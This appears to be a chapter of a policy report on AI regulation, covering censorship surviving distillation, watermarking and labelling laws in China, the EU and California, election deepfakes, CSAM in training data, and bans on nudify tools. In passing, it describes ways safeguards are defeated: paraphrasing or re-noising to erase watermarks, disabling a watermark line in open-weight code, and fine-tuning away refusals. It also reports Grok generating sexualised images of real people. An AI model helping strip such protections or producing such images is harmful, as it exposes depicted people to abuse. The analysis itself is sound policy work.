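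Distillation doesn't always pass on a model's censorship. Some of R1's censorship survived in the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from it. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a case in which none did, reported in July 2026 by the San Francisco company CTGT. CTGT trained a model for financial work on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of them, and CTGT's model answered that there was. The company tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship didn't carry over. Perhaps answers about finance contain little about politics for a model to learn.

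The restrictions in the weights therefore let Beijing reach users abroad whom no Chinese law covers, but only until somebody removes them. Most users won't do this, and companies that build on a Chinese model may not know what to look for.

### The method apart from the censorship

Getty and most of the American authors had to prove from outside what a developer had trained on, and failed. Political content aside, the Chinese system solves this problem by requiring applicants to keep records of their training data and show them before launching a chatbot. The regulator does not have to guess from outputs whether a company filtered its data, as it would with the voluntary filters for dangerous biology. The standard also sets out in advance what companies must achieve, which Lutnick's letter did not, and penalises models that refuse too much.

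The system's weaknesses would remain under any government. The applicant samples its own data and writes its own questions, so the reliability of the figures depends on the CAC's follow-up checks, and the CAC publishes the names of approved services without their test results. A 90% pass rate may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but not for instructions for making a pathogen, where one usable answer in a thousand is too many. Approval is also hard to separate from censorship. A state that can withhold a licence until it likes the answers can use that power on any subject, and a company that depends on the licence will refuse more than the law requires. In the United States, requiring official approval of a chatbot's political answers before launch would almost certainly be an unconstitutional prior restraint. An independent court that could overrule the regulator would make the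 method safer but slower.

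## Labels and watermarks on AI-generated content

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call from what sounded like President Biden. The voice used one of Biden's catchphrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told them, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election", according to iNFOnews' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). Voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. Steve Kramer, a New Orleans political consultant, admitted arranging the calls. He had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with a commercial voice-cloning service.

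The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, fined Kramer $6 million. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) is based on the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids callers to display a false number to cause harm. The calls had shown the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The FCC described the fine as its first involving generative AI (Fortune, 2024), but Kramer would have faced the same penalty if he had hired a human impressionist. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, according to WBUR (2024).

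New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all charges (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). The defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. Jurors don't explain their verdicts, but neither argument concerned how the magician made the voice.

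A rule against the deceptive act works the same way whether the voice came from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a person. Breaches are easy to notice because the victims hear them, and investigators could trace these calls through the telephone companies' records. If Kramer had called from abroad, the FCC could still have fined the American company that carried the calls. But such a rule is enforced after the deception, and the acquittal shows that its effectiveness depends on its wording.

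Labelling laws require people to mark AI-generated content whether or not it deceives anyone. They affect many honest users, and the people most likely to deceive have the most reason to ignore them. They also depend on techniques that work only in some media. For example, a voter who gets an AI-generated phone call can't see a label.

### Visible labels, signed records and hidden signals

A visible label is a caption, an icon or a spoken announcement. People can understand it without special software, but they can also easily crop or edit it out.

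Provenance metadata is harder to fake. The most widely used format is Content Credentials. When an image generator using this format creates a picture, it writes a short record of the tool, the date and any edits. It then calculates a hash, a value that changes if any byte of the file changes, and signs the record and the hash with a private key that only the company holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the file hasn't changed since it was signed.

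Cropping a picture or saving it in another format breaks the seal. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people document events on video, explains that the editing program can then create a new record that links back to the old one. Programs often don't do this, and the group's review of files on major platforms found that this was one of the most common ways provenance information was lost. A screenshot also produces a new file with no record, so a missing record doesn't prove anything about where a file came from.

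A watermark is a pattern of small changes to the pixels, sound or words of the content itself. It can survive copying and some editing, but software can only estimate whether it is there, and usually needs the developer's secret key. It can also be removed. In 2023 Xuandong Zhao and colleagues added random noise to watermarked pictures and used another image model to remove the noise, which erased the watermarks and left the pictures looking much the same.

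*The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) reports that the experts who drafted the EU's labelling code found no single technique that met all the legal requirements, so they asked developers to combine several.

### A watermark made of word choices

Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark has to be in the words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a well-known watermarking method in 2023. It works on tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words.

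1. Before the model writes a word, the software combines the previous word with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into two halves, one of them favoured. The same previous word and key always give the same split.
2. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word as usual.
3. The software raises the probabilities of the favoured words a little and picks the next word.

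To test a text, someone with the key repeats the splits and counts how many words were favoured. A writer who knows nothing about the key will use a favoured word about half the time. In a text of T words, the expected count is therefore T/2, with a standard deviation of √(T × ½ × ½) = √T/2. If the actual count is G, the test score is

z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2)

In 200 words of text without the watermark, the expected number of favoured words is 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If 140 of the words are favoured, z = (140 − 100) / √50 ≈ 5.7. The chance of a count that high without the watermark is about one in 130 million.

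The score depends heavily on length. If the share of favoured words stays at 70%, z equals 0.4√T for a post of T words, so a 20-word post scores only 1.8. Paraphrasing also lowers the score. The favoured half depends on the previous word, so each replaced word disrupts two tests, its own and the next word's. If someone replaces half of the words at random, only a quarter of the original neighbouring pairs survive. The share of favoured words then falls from 70% to 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 50% = 55%.

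| Text | Favoured words | z | Rough chance of this count without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 140 | 5.7 | 1 in 130 million |
| 20 words, unedited | 14 | 1.8 | 1 in 17 |
| 200 words, half replaced | 110 | 1.4 | 1 in 11 |
| 2,000 words, half replaced | 1,100 | 4.5 | 1 in 200,000 |

The threshold for calling a text machine-made affects how many people are wrongly accused. A university that checked 10,000 human-written essays and flagged every score above 2 would wrongly accuse about 230 students. With a threshold of 4, it would probably accuse nobody, but it would need about 100 unedited words to catch a typical watermarked text. Real paraphrasing is less thorough than random replacement. In a later study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that after heavy human paraphrasing, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark at a false alarm rate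 of one in 100,000.

Anthropic began to watermark Claude's text in August 2026, using a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, according to DesignRush (2026). That method samples several candidate words from the model's probabilities and uses a key to choose among them. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic explains how Claude's new text watermark works, flags its limitations* describes how the key influences which wording Claude uses when several are equally natural. Computer code and lists of facts offer fewer such choices, so they carry much less of the watermark than essays.

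Critics complained that a system that influences word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, after discussions with the major providers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

A more serious limitation is that a positive result may not mean Claude wrote the text. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), the test may detect Claude's watermark in a text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. A student who had Claude correct an essay's grammar may get the same result as one who had Claude write it.

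### Reading the watermark and leaving it out

Only Anthropic has the key to Claude's watermark, so outsiders need its help to check a text. PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* (2026) noted that at launch Anthropic had promised a way for others to check but had not delivered it. Switas, a vendor, says text detection has since opened as a private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers, schools and some other groups.

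Restricting access to watermark detectors makes sense because, with a public detector, a cheat could edit a text until the watermark disappeared, or an impostor could edit a human text until one appeared. But restricted access also means that most people can't tell whether a company is marking its text at all. Metadata and visible labels are much easier to check, because a tester can generate a picture and look for them.

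The word-choice method has a bigger weakness with open-weight models. The software adds the watermark after the model has calculated its probabilities, so the weights contain no trace of it. Someone who downloads the weights can run them with ordinary software that has no watermarking step. Users of the first version of Stable Diffusion could switch off its picture watermark by disabling a single line of code. Even on a hosted model, the watermark can depend on the user's settings. According to Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, some older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the settings that control how the software picks words.

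Researchers have trained watermarks into the weights themselves, as Meta's Stable Signature project did for images. Users then can't simply switch the watermark off, but further training on ordinary text or images can remove it, just as fine-tuning removes refusals. A developer can therefore publish a model that watermarks its output by default, and most users will probably leave the watermark in place, but the developer can't stop a determined user from removing it.

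### Who has to label what

China, the EU and California have all made some form of marking compulsory, and each divides the burden differently among developers, users and platforms.

#### China

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and are separate from its approval system for chatbots. Services that generate realistic text, voices, faces or scenes must add a visible or audible label, and every generated file must carry a hidden one in its metadata. A compulsory national standard sets the details, such as requiring the lettering on an image to be at least 5% as high as the image's shorter side.

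Users have to declare AI-generated content when they post it, and platforms have to check the metadata of posts. If the metadata shows that a file is AI-generated, the platform labels the post as such. If there is no metadata but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the label says that it may be. If there is neither, but the platform finds other signs of AI generation, the label says that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. Nobody may remove or forge labels or offer tools for doing so.

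An exception in the measures allows a service to give a user, such as a film-maker, a copy without a visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must keep a record of the request for at least six months. The state can use these records to find out who had an unlabelled copy, which makes labelling easier to enforce but anonymous speech harder.

#### The European Union

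Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, who develop AI systems, to ensure that software can recognise their systems' text, images, audio and video as AI-generated. Deployers, who use the systems, must visibly disclose deepfakes. They must do the same for AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility.

These duties began on 2 August 2026, but in late July an amending law, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus package, gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to mark their output (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Deployers still had to label deepfakes from 2 August. The maximum fine is the same as for the AI Act's rules on training data. A ban on tools for making sexual images of people without their consent also took effect on 2 December (Jarovsky,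 *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

The European Commission published the voluntary code of practice in June 2026. It is separate from the code for general-purpose models. Companies can sign the part for providers, the part for deployers, or both, and roughly 190 have committed to it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) explains that the code is the only compliance tool the Commission has formally assessed as adequate, and that authorities can treat adherence as a reason to lower a fine. Signing does not conclusively prove compliance.

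The Commission's final guidelines, from 20 July, exclude several kinds of output from the marking duty, including translations, source code, short texts and messages between machines. A photorealistic portrait of an invented person can still count as a deepfake, because such a person could plausibly exist. An advertisement needs a label if it makes the product look better than it is, but not if it only shows the product against a generated background.

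The EU rules apply to deployers abroad if people in the EU use the content. Reed Smith's lawyers think a company that posts a deepfake on the open internet will find it hard to avoid the labelling duty without blocking European visitors. But under the guidelines, unforeseeable or unauthorised use of a system in Europe does not by itself trigger the duties for foreign providers. Platforms that only distribute other people's content do not have to label it under Article 50, although the EU's separate law on online platforms gives the largest ones their own duties.

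#### California

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers images, audio and video but not text. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in 2024, and a later law, AB 853, postponed its start to 2 August 2026. Covered companies must embed a hidden disclosure in any such content their systems generate, containing the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free tool that anyone can use to check a file.

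AB 853 extends the duties beyond AI companies. From 1 January 2027, large platforms have to let users inspect the provenance information, and sites that host models for download may not knowingly offer a system that leaves out the disclosures (Mayer Brown (2025)). Cameras and other recording devices will have to start embedding provenance information in 2028, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, who wrote that law. The camera rule covers real recordings rather than generated ones, so a signed photograph can be shown to be authentic even if forgers don't label their fakes.

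A third law, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026 and changed most of the basic duties, including those for open-source developers.

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | September 2025 | August 2026; December 2026 for the output of older systems | August 2026; amended in September |
| Content | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video |
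| Visible label | From the service, and from platforms | From whoever publishes a deepfake or unreviewed text on public matters | Not required |
| Hidden mark | Metadata; watermarks encouraged | Machine-readable mark | Durable hidden disclosure |
| Platforms | Check posts and label them | No duty under Article 50 | Large ones show the provenance data from 2027 |
| Penalty | Set by other laws | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation, for each day |

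### California's quarrel with open source

Under the original law, a company that licensed its system had to require licensees to keep the hidden disclosures. If it learned that a licensee had disabled them, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). In June 2026 GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in opposing the revocation rule. They argued that open-source licences are permanent, and that people can safely build on each other's work only because nobody can withdraw it. They preferred the EU's approach, under which a developer can simply tell users about good practice in the documentation.

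Kühn (2026), in *Another Reason to Give Up GitHub!*, replied for the Software Freedom Conservancy that the coalition had misunderstood its own licences, and that the AI systems in question aren't free software anyway. WITNESS supported this view and pointed out that the GPL, a leading free software licence, itself ends when a user violates it. It also warned that if licences could not be terminated, a licensee who had removed the disclosures could carry on indefinitely.

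The legislature compromised, according to the text on CalMatters. A developer that knows an identifiable licensee has disabled the disclosures now has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to report that it has restored the disclosures or stopped using the system. If the licensee doesn't, the developer reports it to the state's attorney general. Developers have no duty to monitor what licensees do. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, draws from California's recent debates the general principle that a developer's duties should depend on what it actually knows and controls.

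Under the compromise, the developer of a model that anyone can download rarely has to do anything, because it seldom knows who its licensees are. But SB 1000 also made the law much broader for small developers by removing the original threshold, which limited the law to systems with more than a million monthly users. The Build's *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a commentary on the August draft, points out that somebody who publishes a modified image model for download would have the same duties as Google. The final text keeps this change, so on its face the law also covers the seven developers of the open-weight music model ACE-Step 1.5. One clause helps small developers by letting them direct users to somebody else's checking tool instead of running their own.

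SB 1000 requires a disclosure that is "extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only as far as this is technically feasible. According to The Build, someone who has the weights can remove the marking step in an afternoon. A court could therefore decide that the requirement hardly applies to open-weight models, or that nobody may publish them in California. The first reading is more likely, because legislators who had just softened the licensing rule probably did not mean to ban open models. But hosting sites have to decide before January, and The Build expects their lawyers to prefer simple precautions, such as blocking Californian users or refusing models whose developers don't promise that they comply.

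The EU's guidelines draw a clearer line, covering complete open-source systems but not components, such as a model published on its own. Whoever builds a product on the model has to add the mark. This rule is easier to comply with, but nobody is responsible for marking the output when a private user runs the weights at home.

### What audits found

The best evidence on how developers and platforms mark AI content was collected before the European and Californian duties took effect, so it shows the situation those laws were meant to change. In a 2025 study, Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University examined 50 widely used image generators. Only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking, and only 18% put a visible label on deepfakes.

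A mark is of little use if the platform discards it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's generator Sora, with its Content Credentials intact, to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look. The same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported on a test in which five platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of about 500 AI-generated posts. Google and Meta failed to label some content from their own generators.

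Both kinds of audit are cheap and need no cooperation from the companies. Testers generate the pictures themselves, so a missing label is clear evidence of a failure. Proving a breach from a suspicious picture already in circulation is much harder, because the generator may have left out the mark, an editor or a platform may have stripped it, or the picture may be a real photograph.

Enforcement has only begun. Poland's AI office, which began work on 28 October 2026, was the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese report on the December deadline. The office can inspect companies, order them to fix violations or stop using a system, and impose fines. But common European standards for marking and detection are unfinished, which makes it harder to prove that a company's method is inadequate. The code's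 signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work with one another.

China started earlier. In April 2025, before the measures took effect, the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign that targeted missing labels, among other things. By June it had reported acting against 3,700 accounts and removing 960,000 items, though it did not say how many of these cases concerned labels. When the measures took effect, WeChat, Douyin and other big platforms introduced labelling tools for their users.

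Many US state laws require labels on AI-generated political advertisements. A September 2026 report cited in *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026) found that such advertisements were common in the midterm campaigns but inconsistently disclosed.

### Election deepfakes and free speech

Some states went beyond labels and restricted deceptive political content directly, and federal judges have struck down several of these laws. In July 2024 the political satirist Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement that used a cloned voice to make Kamala Harris, then vice-president, call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". California responded in September with AB 2839, which let people sue over materially deceptive election content, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label it. Kohls sued, and Judge John Mendez blocked most of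 AB 2839 within weeks.

Under AB 2839, a satirist could avoid liability by labelling the video as manipulated, in letters as large as the largest other text on the screen. In Kohls's video, a label that size would have filled the screen. Judge Mendez accepted that deepfakes pose real risks but thought the state's response was too broad. In August 2025 he struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. He also struck down AB 2655, because it conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

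Courts have since ruled against similar laws in Hawaii and, in September 2026, Montana, although the Montana ruling was narrow, according to Mills. More than 30 states had such laws by June 2026. They range from requiring a disclaimer to letting a candidate sue over a copied voice or face.

Kramer's calls to New Hampshire voters raise an easier constitutional question than Kohls's video. The calls misled people about how voting works, and the Supreme Court has indicated that states may forbid messages intended to do that. A narrow law against lies about when, where and how to vote would cover Kramer's fake Biden calls but not Kohls's fake Harris video. It would also cover a leaflet with the same lie, which is another reason to base the law on the act rather than the technology.

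California's AI Transparency Act is easier to defend in court than AB 2839 because it requires data in a file rather than a message on a speaker's screen. SB 1000 dropped the Act's original requirement to offer users a visible label. But the Act still forces companies to disclose facts, and a company could challenge it with the argument xAI made against California's training data law. The EU does not have this particular problem, though its rules allow a less prominent disclosure for art and satire.

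### When only some fakes carry labels

Labeling some content may also mislead people about unlabeled content. In a 2020 experiment, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed people true and false news headlines and asked which they would share. People who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. When the researchers put warnings on some of the false headlines, people were willing to share 16.1% of the false headlines with warnings and 36.2% of the false headlines without them. Some readers apparently assumed that a headline without a warning had been checked and found true.

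These figures give a rough estimate of the fraction of fakes that must be labelled before labelling reduces sharing. If a fraction p is labelled, people would share 16.1p + 36.2(1 − p) percent of all the fakes, which equals the original 29.8% when p is about 0.32. Below that, labelling would slightly increase sharing, and Indicator's audit found labels on only about 30% of its test posts. The comparison is loose, because the experiment used warnings that a headline was false, and the extra trust in unlabelled items probably grows with the fraction that is labelled. But it suggests that a law covering only the big hosted services could do some harm if much of the deceptive material comes from downloaded models.

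In defending California's law, WITNESS similarly argues that if some AI content is marked and the rest looks the same without marks, the public learns that marks are unreliable. The group concludes that the law should also cover licensees who remove the disclosures. A critic could use the same evidence to argue that platforms should present a mark only as information about a file's origin and never suggest that unmarked files are authentic.

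A label can also make honest people less credible. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi asked almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain to rate headlines, some labelled as AI-generated. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate, even those that were true or written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. If a platform turned watermarks into visible labels, readers might trust a true article less because its writer had Claude proofread it. Creators therefore have a reason to remove marks even when they have nothing to hide. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, also points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know that AI made it.

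## Sexual deepfakes and child abuse images: laws on datasets, tools and images

Labelling a sexual deepfake as AI-generated does little for the person it depicts, because the picture can humiliate her even if nobody believes it is real. Legislators have mostly relied on criminal law and duties on platforms instead, and for this one kind of harm they have written rules for datasets, tools and images. The rules are strictest for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In Britain it is a crime to make, possess or distribute it, whether it came from a camera or an AI model.

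### Illegal images in a public dataset

LAION-5B, the list of captioned web images behind Stable Diffusion, had about 5.8 billion entries. In December 2023, Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory showed in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of these entries led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Child-protection organisations keep digital fingerprints of known illegal images, and software can compare these with the fingerprints of other images without anyone having to look at them. Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside experts confirmed about a third.

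That is roughly one suspected entry in 1.8 million. Someone who checked 4,000 entries by hand, as China's chatbot standard recommends, would have had about a 0.2% chance of finding even one. Fingerprint matching works much better, but it finds only images that somebody has already reported.

Thiel could run this search because LAION publishes its list. A company that collects its own images may have the same problem without outsiders knowing, and for illegal content, the EU's public summary of training data covers only the measures the provider took. The list contained links rather than pictures, so the legal risk fell mainly on people who had downloaded the pictures. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone with the full dataset had CSAM "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it".

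LAION withdrew the list immediately. On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had removed 2,236 links after checking the list against others from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

The cleaned list helps future developers but does not change models already trained on the old one. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised LAION's improvements but wanted distributors to withdraw the older models that could still produce child abuse images. That same week, the company Runway removed an early version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, though other people already had copies.

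Nobody knows how much the thousand or so confirmed images contributed to what these models can do. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford group thought the images probably had some influence. A model deletion order as broad as the one against Everalbum would not have depended on the size of that influence, and could in principle have applied to every model trained on the list.

### Britain's offence for AI tools

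Offenders also modify ordinary image models to produce CSAM and sell the results to each other. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that existing law covered the images but not these modified models. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up 26,385% from the year before, which implies about 13 in 2024. It also found a webpage with links to models that imitated 128 named victims.

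Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The Act defines this as a thing "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images or helping to create them. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so a file of weights clearly fits. Because the offence depends on the tool's purpose, prosecutors would not have to show that the weights contain a copy of any image, a point the parties disputed in the Getty and GEMA cases.

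The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April, but ministers had not brought its offence for CSAM tools into force by 25 August, when the official text still marked it as "prospective" in all parts of the United Kingdom. DWF, a law firm that advises police forces, lists provisions on "image generators" among those that began in June, but the official text shows that these did not include the offence for CSAM tools.

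#### Why possession matters for downloaded models

Unlike a duty on the developer, a possession offence applies separately to each person who keeps a copy of the weights. The developer's location doesn't matter, nor does whether the developer still exists or how many times the file has changed hands. If police find the model on a laptop seized in another investigation, they don't have to prove that the owner generated an image with it. The offence also applies to British nationals and companies that commit it abroad.

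Detecting the model is harder because outsiders cannot see files on a private computer. The same Act lets border officers make a suspect unlock a device, and a scan for known abuse images then takes about 15 seconds. As the government describes it, the scan would not recognise a model. Police would have to rely on informants, payment records and searches they already had reason to make.

A person has a defence if they received a tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they possessed or supplied one without knowing or having cause to suspect what it was. The accused has to prove the defence, and people who made or adapted the tool cannot rely on lack of knowledge. A site that hosts models commits no offence if it did not know what a user had uploaded and promptly removes the file once it finds out.

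The government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". A general image model is not "made or adapted" for abuse, even if somebody can misuse it, so the offence gives its developer little reason to add safeguards. This limit protects lawful software but leaves the original model available for offenders to modify.

#### Permission to test

GEMA tested ChatGPT by asking it for song lyrics. A charity or developer that tested an image model for CSAM in the same way could commit a crime if the model produced any. The government's answer is a "technology testing defence", also in the Act, which lets a minister authorise suitable organisations to possess these tools for purposes such as finding out what they can do. Researchers need this authorisation even if their intentions are good. Until ministers use this power, outsiders have less legal room to test for this harm than for copied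 songs.

An American version of the possession offence would face constitutional difficulties. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that involved no real child. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, and the government appealed. Images of real children have much less constitutional protection, so a narrower American offence covering models that generate images of identifiable victims might survive.

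### Grok in January 2026

Modified models circulate among people who know they are breaking the law, but Grok, xAI's chatbot, was available to anyone with an account on the social network X and replied to users publicly. In the first days of 2026, reports spread that people were using it to create sexualised images of real women and of children. Regulators did not need to inspect the model because the evidence was appearing in people's feeds.

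Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok the following weekend, then restored access within weeks. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator opened a formal case on 12 January, and X said on 15 January, ten days after Ofcom's first contact, that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

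CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* notes that the UK Information Commissioner's Office also began an investigation, and the European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January under the EU's law on online platforms. Public anger and the threat of being blocked probably did as much as any particular legal duty to make X act so quickly. The change was possible only because xAI runs Grok on its own servers.

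*UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still produced sexualised images after the change, even when users said the people in them had not consented. In court, xAI has said its image tool has "rigorous protections" against this. In July it began suing users it accuses of getting round its safeguards.

By October, Ofcom still had not decided whether X broke the law. On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content, after X fixed a weakness that had let some unverified accounts reach pornography. If Ofcom finds enough evidence, it will next issue a provisional decision, to which X can respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious continuing cases, a court can also order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers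 to block it, which gives Ofcom some power over a company with no assets in Britain.

The case also showed that British law can cover an AI image without covering the tool that made it. On 3 February, Ofcom concluded that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in the investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert. Britain's Online Safety Act covers AI images that users share on a social network just as it covers other posts. But Katten, a law firm, explains that a chatbot can fall outside the Act if people interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* says the government can now extend the Act's duties to providers of AI services.

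Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence under British criminal law to create a purported intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, which a minister signed on 15 January, brought these offences into force. They apply to the user, whichever model that person uses.

### Bans on "nudify" services

Some services exist mainly to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites that had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. The lawsuit relied on existing laws against unfair business practices and deepfake pornography, and several of the sites went offline or blocked Californians. Such lawsuits target individual operators, and a new site costs little to set up, so legislators have tried to ban the service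 itself.

#### Minnesota

A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026 forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo did not. It is the first law of its kind in the United States. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the penalty as $500,000 per violation. xAI sued five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment.

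Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law in September, mostly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the lawsuit continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

The best argument against the law is that it also covers harmless uses. Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for Grok, makes this case in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*. In 2020 Minnesota's highest court upheld an earlier law against sharing private sexual images. That law defined the images carefully, required intent and a lack of consent, and had seven exemptions, including for medicine, journalism and research. Masnick considers the new law far broader. A tool that works only with the consent of the person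 shown could be as much at risk as one built for harassment.

Minnesota replies that its law is narrowly tailored, as Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026) reports. The state has also defended the law as a response to the amount of CSAM that tools like Grok generate. This is a weak defence of the law's breadth, because other laws already forbid CSAM and the ban also covers images of adults. A stronger argument is that once a website has made an image, the victim has to find it and get it removed, perhaps many times. The ban can spare victims that work, and the state could keep this benefit while adding an exception for consent.

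#### The European Union

The EU's ban is part of Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. It starts on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The Commission had not proposed the ban. The Council, which represents the member states, added it in March, two months after the Grok scandal began, and Parliament adopted a similar position.

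Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) describes the three parts of the EU ban. Companies may not sell or supply AI systems whose purpose is to create child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. They may not supply systems that lack reasonable safety measures against such use. Businesses and other deployers may not use a system to create the images. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the final text excludes edits that do not increase the exposure of intimate parts, so ordinary retouching remains legal. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

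The clause on safety measures covers general tools such as Grok, which the British offence for modified models does not. It does not specify how much a developer must do when users can remove the safeguards. For a hosted service, regulators can test the filters and ask for better ones. For an open-weight image model, "reasonable" might mean filtering the training data before release, or only including safeguards that most users leave in place. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the ban does not cover them and national criminal law has to.

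### The Take It Down Act

The main American law, the Take It Down Act, regulates the publication of images rather than how they are made. The act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required websites and apps that host users' content to offer a way to report these images. Platforms must remove a reported image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to FTC (2026). Each violation carries a civil penalty of $53,088.

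Victims can see for themselves when a platform breaches its duty, and can report it on an FTC website. They don't have to know how the picture was made, so the duty works whether it came from a hosted model, a downloaded model or a camera. But they have to find each place where the picture appears, and an edited version may need a new request, since the duty covers identical copies.

The FTC took its first public enforcement step, also in May, when it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, as JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reported. The FTC wrote that the companies appear to lack the required removal process, but that this is not a formal finding. It did not tell them to stop offering the tools, so under this Act a nudify site could answer the complaint by adding a working request form, although its users could still be prosecuted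 for what they publish. Britain's Crime and Policing Act also includes a 48-hour removal duty.

| Rule | Who has to obey | Effect on a model at home | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence for CSAM tools | Anyone who makes, keeps or supplies one | Keeping it is a crime | Passed; not in force in August 2026 |
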